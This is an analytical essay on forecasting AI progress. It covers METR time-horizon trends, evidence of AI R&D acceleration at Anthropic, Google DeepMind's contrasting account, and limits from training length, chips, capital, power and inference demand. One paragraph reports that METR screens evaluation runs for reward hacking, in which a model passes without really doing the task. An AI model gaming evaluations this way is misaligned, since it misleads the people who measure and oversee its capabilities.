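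Inaccurate estimates of task length distorted the trend in one of the original study's checks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had estimated how long each bug would take to fix. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found with their own tasks. The estimates were too low, particularly for the easiest bugs, which shortened the horizons of weaker models and made the trend look steeper.

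Human time also depends on who does the work. On a small set of METR's internal coding tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. By those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. If the ratio is the same for tasks of every length, the choice of worker changes only the level of the time horizon, not its growth rate. I suspect the ratio varies, since a newcomer may need a fixed amount of time to learn the code and then work at a similar speed, but METR's sample is too small to tell.

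The evidence on the mix of tasks is divided. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. This suggests that messiness lowers performance without changing how fast it improves, at least through early 2025.

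Naam sees a widening gap between METR's scale and real work, which suggests the opposite. He puts 80% horizons on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. The growth comparison covers only four months at one company, and employees may have changed the tasks they gave the models during that time. I give more weight to the size of the gap, which is too large to be explained by uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans.

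In some fields, the relationship between human time and AI success is too weak for a horizon to mean much. METR's 2025 comparison of fields leaves out a benchmark if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models tested. At a β of 0.25, the 80% horizon would be 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a small change in the success threshold could change the horizon a lot.

On METR's own tasks, the success threshold has had little effect on the slope. The original study found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons and 207 days for 50% horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's two horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the curve with the same β for every model predicts held-out results better than METR's original on 11 of their 12 measures. In that version, the 80% horizon is always a fixed fraction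 of the 50% horizon, so the two doubling times must be equal. To learn whether reliability is improving at its own rate, METR would need enough short and medium tasks to measure 80% success directly.

The fitting procedure can also change the slope. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress. METR warns that results have become more sensitive to modeling choices as models approach the limit of what its tasks can measure.

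A higher token limit makes the trend steeper if newer models make better use of it, as AISI found in cybersecurity. METR reviews runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task. Any cases it missed would raise the measured time horizon, and would also make the trend steeper if newer models were better at finding such shortcuts.

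## Finding out why a slope has changed

METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as in its original study, and the ECI rises 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among the others. Whether a forecaster should extend a new slope depends on what caused it. Five questions, taken in this order, deal with the simpler causes first:

1. Is the bend larger than the noise in the data?
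2. Does it appear in several measures?
3. Is one developer catching up with the others?
4. Did training compute make a one-time jump?
5. Has a new driver entered?

A change in slope that is no larger than the noise needs no explanation, and one that appears in only one measure may come from the tests. Catching up and one-time jumps are real progress, but they don't justify extending the steeper line. A new driver might justify extending it, but we would then need to forecast that driver separately.

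### Noise and agreement between measures

A flexible curve will fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is poor evidence of a bend. Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration instead tested how well each of eight candidate curves predicted results it hadn't yet been fitted to. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time, ranging from one that steepens only slightly to a hyperbola.

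The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions missed later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring their errors again after each addition. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

Companies that release models more often can seem to progress faster, so in one version of the data Epoch AI interpolated values for the days between record-setting models. It also removed observations in turn to see whether a different curve would fit best.

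Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. These lines showed reasoning models making a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not settle on a growth rate. Starting from 6 ECI points a year, doubling the rate and tripling it give forecasts 12 points apart after two years, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace.

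The three measures are not fully independent, because all of them draw heavily on programming or mathematics, and some tests in the mathematics index also feed into the ECI. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change in slope.

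The study gives stronger evidence for when the slope changed than for why. Over the same few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, so splitting the data by date or model type can't separate the effects of these changes.

### One model far above the line

Claude Mythos Preview started a dispute in spring 2026 about whether progress had sped up again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives one estimate of the jump in its title. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expected the model's 80% time horizon to be around six hours, which would be six months of progress in two months.

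Todd first considers chance, since one result should barely change the best estimate of a trend. Suppose ten models are released at even intervals over two years, and the first nine fall on a line that rises 14 points a year. If the last one scores 6 points above that line, refitting raises the slope to only about 15.5 points a year. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI, so part of its jump may have been catching up.

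The slope may also have changed because of an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. Such a jump brings future progress forward, but the developer can't keep repeating it.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate of the relationship between compute and capability gives a rough idea of the effect. On their scale, five times as much training compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 points, about half a year of frontier progress. If Anthropic had also used five times as much data, compute would have risen 25-fold and the gain would have been about a year. Size alone could therefore account for the whole jump. The inference from price to size is the weak point, and Anthropic's December disclosure about its training compute doesn't give a figure for Mythos.

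AI might also have begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic rejected this explanation for Mythos, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and it noted that the AI models available at the time were less capable. It said this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly, because the details were sensitive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pre-training. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since people can both improve a training run and make it larger.

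Only later models could show whether Mythos was a single step or the start of a steeper line. Suppose a developer's score rises 15 points a year, with a one-time jump of 6 points:

| Months | Score without the jump | Score with the jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 11.25 | 17.25 |
| 12 | 15 | 21 |

A line fitted to all five scores with the jump rises 22 points a year, almost 1.5 times the true rate. The last three scores still rise at 15 points a year. A forecaster who had only the first three scores could not tell the two cases apart.

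### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn there were several later models, including some unreleased Anthropic models, and METR saw their scores. For eleven weeks from mid-August, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

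The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by METR's comparison, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

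The interval excludes a constant slope, but it covers only statistical error. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

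Whether Mythos was a jump matters here too. Mowshowitz argues that a single step at Mythos with no change in slope could fit the public models alone, but not once the internal models are included. He says adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. Two of the internal results seem to be versions of models that Anthropic released, so they add less information than separate models would.

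| Estimate | Recent slope compared with earlier slope |
| --- | --- |
| METR, main measurement | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4x |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63x to 1.69x |
| METR, overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

None of these versions gives a flat or falling rate, so a real acceleration at Anthropic is likely, though its size is much less certain. On dprkay's reading of the chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A 1.4-fold speed-up from that earlier rate would put the recent trend at 21.

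METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This fits the low training compute that Anthropic disclosed for most of its 2026 models. But dprkay points out that METR's statement may refer only to the change in slope, so there could still have been a one-time increase in training compute for Mythos.

METR then guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the trend rose from 15 to 29 points a year, AI supplied about 11 of the 14 extra points, or 38% of all current progress. Without AI's help the rate would be about 18 points a year, still faster than before. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

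### What Anthropic removed

Readers can examine the evidence for the slope much better than the evidence for its cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

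The published report also leaves out one quoted Anthropic researcher's favorite interpretation, describing it only as a non-AI factor. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven quoted researchers mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Compute for experiments is another possible factor, since Anthropic's total spending on compute more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026 and some of that presumably went to research. METR saw internal data on headcount and training compute, so it may have had good reasons to think these factors were small, but outsiders can't check.

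There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's own figures were also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

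The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Applying it therefore requires measuring the slope and working out why it changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

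### Catching up

In November 2026, the forum writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The frontier's ECI slope roughly doubled in 2024, and nostalgebraist finds that this change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without internal data. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

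Two doublings don't necessarily produce a fourfold speed-up. In a toy example, Company A improves by 6 points a year, then by 12 points a year after year 1. Company B improves by 7 points a year, then by 14 points a year after year 2.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Record | Yearly gain in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 106 | 107 | 107 | 7 |
| 2 | 118 | 114 | 118 | 11 |
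| 3 | 130 | 128 | 130 | 12 |
| 4 | 142 | 142 | 142 | 12 |
| 5 | 154 | 156 | 156 | 14 |
| 6 | 166 | 170 | 170 | 14 |

Company B's rate doubles, but the record speeds up only from 12 to 14 points a year, and only after B takes the lead. Applying B's doubling to the record's old slope would give a forecast of 24 points a year. METR's estimate is lower with all developers included, as we would expect if some of Anthropic's speed-up, like B's, did not carry over to the record.

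Timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, well before Anthropic's slope changed. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning long after first adopting it. That could easily have happened, but confirming it would require knowing how Anthropic divided its training compute over time. METR saw a breakdown of training compute by stage that the public did not see.

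If a company is only catching up, its progress should slow to the frontier's usual rate once it leads, unless its own rate was higher to begin with. Fable 5.2 scored six points above the line fitted to earlier record-setting reasoning models, which is evidence for a real change at the frontier. But it is only one model and, as with Mythos, results from its successors are needed to confirm the change.

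### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that speedup at roughly tenfold, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day. Cotra thinks this is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate with one another. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

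The calculation starts from effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all of the acceleration. With a as the overall speed-up and s as the share of the old growth that came from training compute, efficiency must grow faster by a factor of:

m = (a − s) / (1 − s)

If the slope has doubled, m is 2.5 when compute supplied a third of the old growth and 3 when it supplied half. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. The lower end may fit Anthropic better. If compute for the most capable models had grown only 1.6x a year and efficiency 16x, compute's share of the old growth would have been 14% and m about 2.2.

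The next step is from efficiency to labor. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

research effort = labor^w × experiment compute^(1 − w)

With equal weights (w = 0.5) and no extra experiment compute, labor has to rise by a factor of m², so if m is between 2 and 3, labor has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9. The table shows the results for other weights when s is 40%. The middle column is for a doubling that was only 80% due to AI.

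| Weight on labor (w) | Progress 1.4x | Progress 1.8x | Progress 2x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.4x | 4.1x |
| 0.5 | 2.8x | 5.4x | 7.1x |
| 0.3 | 5.5x | 17x | 26x |

In every case labor speeds up more than progress does, which supports Cotra's main point. The multiple depends heavily on w, which nobody has measured well for AI research. The formula also assumes that more labor can always make up for a shortage of experiment compute. If experiments were a hard limit, no amount of extra labor would double the pace of progress.

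Cotra's last step is from 4–9x to about 10x. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In the past, growth in staff and compute made up for this, but faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

The required speed-up depends heavily on how long AI has driven the faster pace. If combined research effort had to double every year to maintain the old pace, and m is 2.7, effort now has to grow 6.3x a year. If only labor can make up the difference, the required speed-up grows about tenfold each year from the original 7x. It reaches 13x after three months, 23x after six and more than 70x after a year. Cotra's figure therefore fits best if AI has driven the faster pace for only a few months, as METR's view of late 2025 would suggest. It would also fit a longer period if ideas get harder to find more slowly than in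 this example.

As a check, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12x speed-up. Their rough agreement with the 10x figure is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that past research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Evidence from code supports a lower minimum. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity under every standard economic model he tried. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is generous because AI can write long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Both estimates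 could be right, because Kwa's is a lower bound on the effect of coding agents in an earlier quarter.

### How strong the loop is

Cotra's calculation starts from progress and works back to labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, works from labor to progress and asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if compute were held fixed. He divides the loop into stages and considers how METR's findings bear on each one.

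More capable models first have to supply more research labor. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ECI progress produced far more extra labor than he would have expected.

More labor must then increase total research effort, even without more compute. He changes his mind only slightly. A doubling in the pace of progress without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, or whether scale-dependent improvements would run out if training runs stopped growing.

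Finally, more effort has to produce more capability. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he had thought, since non-AI factors probably made progress easier in late 2025. He adds that someone who accepts that progress doubled but doubts that AI caused it has to conclude that ordinary research effort became more productive, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot.

Davidson considers an accelerating loop more likely than before but is still unsure whether it will happen. His estimate of how soon AI will fully automate AI research changed more than his estimate of what would happen afterward. I find it useful to separate these estimates because METR's data cover a period in which people still did much of the work, and they provide little evidence about how much labor can achieve without more compute.

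### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

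Another possible reason for that score is that Google was catching up. According to the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Argon's ECI of 166 tied Claude Fable 5.1 and brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. As with Anthropic, a company that is catching up can beat its own trend without changing the industry trend.

A month later, the emphasis had changed. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

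The two statements can both be true. Suppose a company used to gain 14 points a year from human work. It now gains 10 from human work, because ideas have become harder to find, and 4 from AI assistance. The total is still 14 points a year, so progress hasn't accelerated, but AI now supplies 29% of the gains. Google DeepMind may also have gained more from AI between the two statements, or the interview statement may have been worded less carefully than the one in the report. There isn't enough public data to choose between these explanations.

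If using AI to write most of a company's code automatically doubled its progress, Google DeepMind should have seen a speed-up similar to Anthropic's, but it did not. Either Anthropic uses AI for more of the work that limits progress, or some of its acceleration has another cause. A forecast for the whole industry should therefore not apply Anthropic's speed-up to every developer.

### A driver that feeds on the trend

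The strength of AI research assistance depends on how capable models are, which it also helps to improve, whereas chips, money and training time would still exist if models stopped improving. It acts mainly by speeding up algorithmic progress, so listing it as a separate factor next to algorithmic efficiency would count the same gain twice.

When AI contributes to its own progress, the slope depends on how high the curve has already risen, so naive extrapolation fails. A decomposition with fixed growth rates also fails, even if it includes AI's current contribution, because it projects that contribution forward as if later models would help no more than today's.

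Two opposing effects determine what happens instead. Better models help more, while faster progress uses up the easier ideas. Suppose an index used to rise 14 points a year and AI has just doubled that. In the strong version of the loop, AI's multiplier doubles again with every 28 points gained, and progress slows by half for every 28 points the index rises above its old trend line. In the weak version, the multiplier needs 56 points to double, and every 14 points above the old line halve the pace. (Ordinary growth in staff and compute offsets the difficulty along the old line.) With the rate updated once a year, the total gains are:

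| Year | Old rate | Fixed at the new rate | Strong loop | Weak loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 | 68 | 48 |
| 3 | 42 | 84 | 124 | 67 |

All three forecasts that include AI's help agree after one year. By year 3, the strong loop has gained almost twice as much as the weak one, and the fixed-rate forecast is wrong in both cases. In the weak loop, progress falls back to about 19 points a year, even though AI's help keeps growing.

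METR observed roughly one year of doubled progress at Anthropic, so the slope alone can't show which column applies. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, which corresponds to a very strong loop. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

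Delays make the loop harder to measure. Researchers need time to learn how to use a new model well, and the improvements they find with it appear only after the next training run. Dprkay guesses that progress in pre-training methods takes three to six months longer to show up than progress in post-training. A change in slope can therefore result from models released two or three generations earlier. To estimate the loop's strength, a forecaster needs repeated measurements like METR's, from more than one company, of how much each generation of models sped up the research behind later ones.

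## Projecting each driver against its own limit

AI systems that speed up research still need chips, money and time to train their successors. For each of these drivers, a forecaster has to ask what will stop its growth, when that will happen, and whether another driver can make up for the lost growth.

### The longest useful training run

Training time has an unusual limit, because developers have a reason to stop lengthening runs even if nothing prevents them. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, which gives its chips more time to work, or start late, with better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this choice into a formula. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and the developer has a fixed budget and keeps the same chips and methods throughout the run.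 A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then provides effective compute in proportion to:

L × e^(−gL)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, L, while the second shrinks because a longer run has to start with older technology. Their product is greatest when L = 1/g.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs to growth of 1.35x a year in chip performance per dollar and 3x in algorithmic efficiency. Their natural logs are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months). The formula gives these results for other lengths:

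| Length of run | Effective compute by the deadline, relative to the best length |
| --- | --- |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Effective compute has a broad peak, so the benefit of longer training runs fades well before the limit. Extending a run from 6 months to 8.6 adds 43% to the training time but only 6% to effective compute.

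In Epoch AI's sample of 38 models, the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. If that trend continues, training time would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Another version of the analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, allows runs of up to a year and puts the date at March 2029.

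Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain input. If it improves 10x a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, the longest useful training run would be only 4.6 months, and the trend in run length would have passed that limit around the middle of 2025. If AI is speeding up algorithmic research, that also shortens the limit.

Budget growth also affects the limit. Epoch AI left it out of the 8.6-month figure because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version of the formula that covers this case. In that version, growing budgets still favor a later start, because chips added during a run have to use the older methods. With the updated inputs and training costs growing 2.4x a year, it gives a limit of about seven months, which the trend would have reached in autumn 2026.

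The formula doesn't apply to a developer that rents a small part of a cloud's capacity. Such a developer would do better to wait and then use many chips briefly. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, but they rent so much of it, on such long contracts, that their position is closer to an owner's.

As the physical split showed, training compute would grow 2.38x a year instead of about 3.65x if training runs stopped getting longer. Over three years, it would grow 13.5-fold instead of 48-fold. The loss is smaller with the newer rate of 1.4x a year for training time, because compute would have grown only 37-fold with longer runs. To keep compute growing 3.65x a year without longer runs, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run by 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x.

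### Chips and shares of the world's supply

Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

The 2.5x rate applies to the chips sold each quarter, but the total stock can grow faster for a while. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 GPUs, roughly three times the total a year earlier. If sales grow 2.5x a year and no chips are retired, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, and its growth rate then gradually approaches 2.5x.

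A developer can outgrow the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. The time this can last depends on its current share s, the largest share m it could reach, and the two growth factors:

years = ln(m / s) / ln(developer's growth factor / world's growth factor)

In the earlier example, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's compute (the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025), and their compute grows 4x a year.

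| Growth of world compute | Years to reach half | Years to reach all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3x a year | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 2.5x a year | 1.9 | 3.4 |

A modest slowdown in world supply therefore removes about two of the 5.6 years. The practical limit is probably closer to half of the supply than all of it, because other customers hold long-term contracts for much of it. Google and Meta also need many of their chips for other work, such as recommending videos and ads.

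A single training run can grow much more before reaching its limit. At 40% utilization, the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months, or 30 times as much as Grok 4's training used. World chip supply will therefore limit a developer's total compute long before it limits how large a training run the developer can do.

Chips have become faster partly by using shorter number formats, which have taken three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's current chips support 4-bit numbers, and two more halvings would reduce a number to a single bit, the shortest possible. Other improvements in chip design could continue after that, so the limit on speed per chip has no clear date.

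Memory is a more immediate concern. It makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Alderson argues in *The coming AI compute crunch* that memory supply limits new capacity more than money does.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditures (long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

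Spending growth of 84% and a 30% yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar multiply to 2.4x, close to the measured 2.5x growth in new capacity. Chip supply and money should therefore not count as two independent drivers. If spending stopped growing, yearly additions would grow only about 1.3x a year, but the stock would keep growing for years. If spending leveled off after 2027 in the example above, the stock would grow 1.8x in 2028 and 1.6x in 2029.

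At 84% a year, the four companies' spending would reach about $2.5 trillion in 2028 and $8.4 trillion in 2030, or roughly 2% and 7% of today's world output. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, which the company announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Of that $34.5 billion, they lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on the other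 $30 billion, most of which pays 5.75%.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. That seems right for deals of this size, but the guarantees may be harder to repeat. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first in a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same ratio of guarantees to capacity, 20 gigawatts could require up to $600 billion in guarantees. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital is already the main bottleneck, and cites a McKinsey projection that nearly $7 trillion would be needed by 2030.

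Lenders expect revenue to repay these debts. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The combined figure is somewhat too high because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. If their revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Growth therefore has to slow by then unless AI greatly enlarges the economy.

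The same choice comes sooner for compute. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of AI compute, compute growth of 4x a year would require total AI capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### Power and construction time

OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x. Compute per watt has been improving about 1.3x a year, so OpenAI's plan implies compute growth of about 3.4x a year, slightly slower than its recent 4x. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion up front per gigawatt, the extra ten gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, though OpenAI wouldn't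 have to pay for all of it.

The largest single systems are on a similar path. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their power needs doubled every year, which implies about 9 gigawatts for the leading system in 2030. Electricity on that scale takes time to arrange. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

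| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
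| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps, waiting to see the returns on each step before funding the next, so longer lead times slow expansion. When the analysis came out, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. Extending that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI projects one around 2035 when it includes lead times in its model.

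The length of the delay depends on how lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 powers of ten, so adding one year per power of ten would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI gets five years by letting the delays accumulate from step to step.

Investors also haven't waited, contrary to the argument's assumption. OpenAI's compute spending is on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic raised much of its debt before its revenue surged. Developers can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

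Physical delays are nevertheless showing up. Besides Microsoft's late deliveries, Epoch AI expects no data center to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expects the capacity record to return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028. Long lead times do make supply easier to forecast, since a chip factory not already under way will add little before the end of 2030.

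### Customers and training runs on the same chips

Developers need the same chips to serve customers, run agents and train models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the world's capacity to generate tokens with the demand for them. It calculates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, then adjusts the result to match 111 real tests. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

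These chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion for requests with 25,000, and 500 million for requests with 128,000. Long requests are common when agents work on software. Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

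At the high end of that range, supply is five times demand for short requests but one-eighth of demand for the longest ones. Supply grows about 3.4x a year and demand about 10x, so the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9x a year. At that rate, a fivefold surplus would disappear in 18 months. In the most favorable case, with short requests and the lowest demand, the surplus would last more than four years. The growth rates are therefore more informative than any single date for a shortage.

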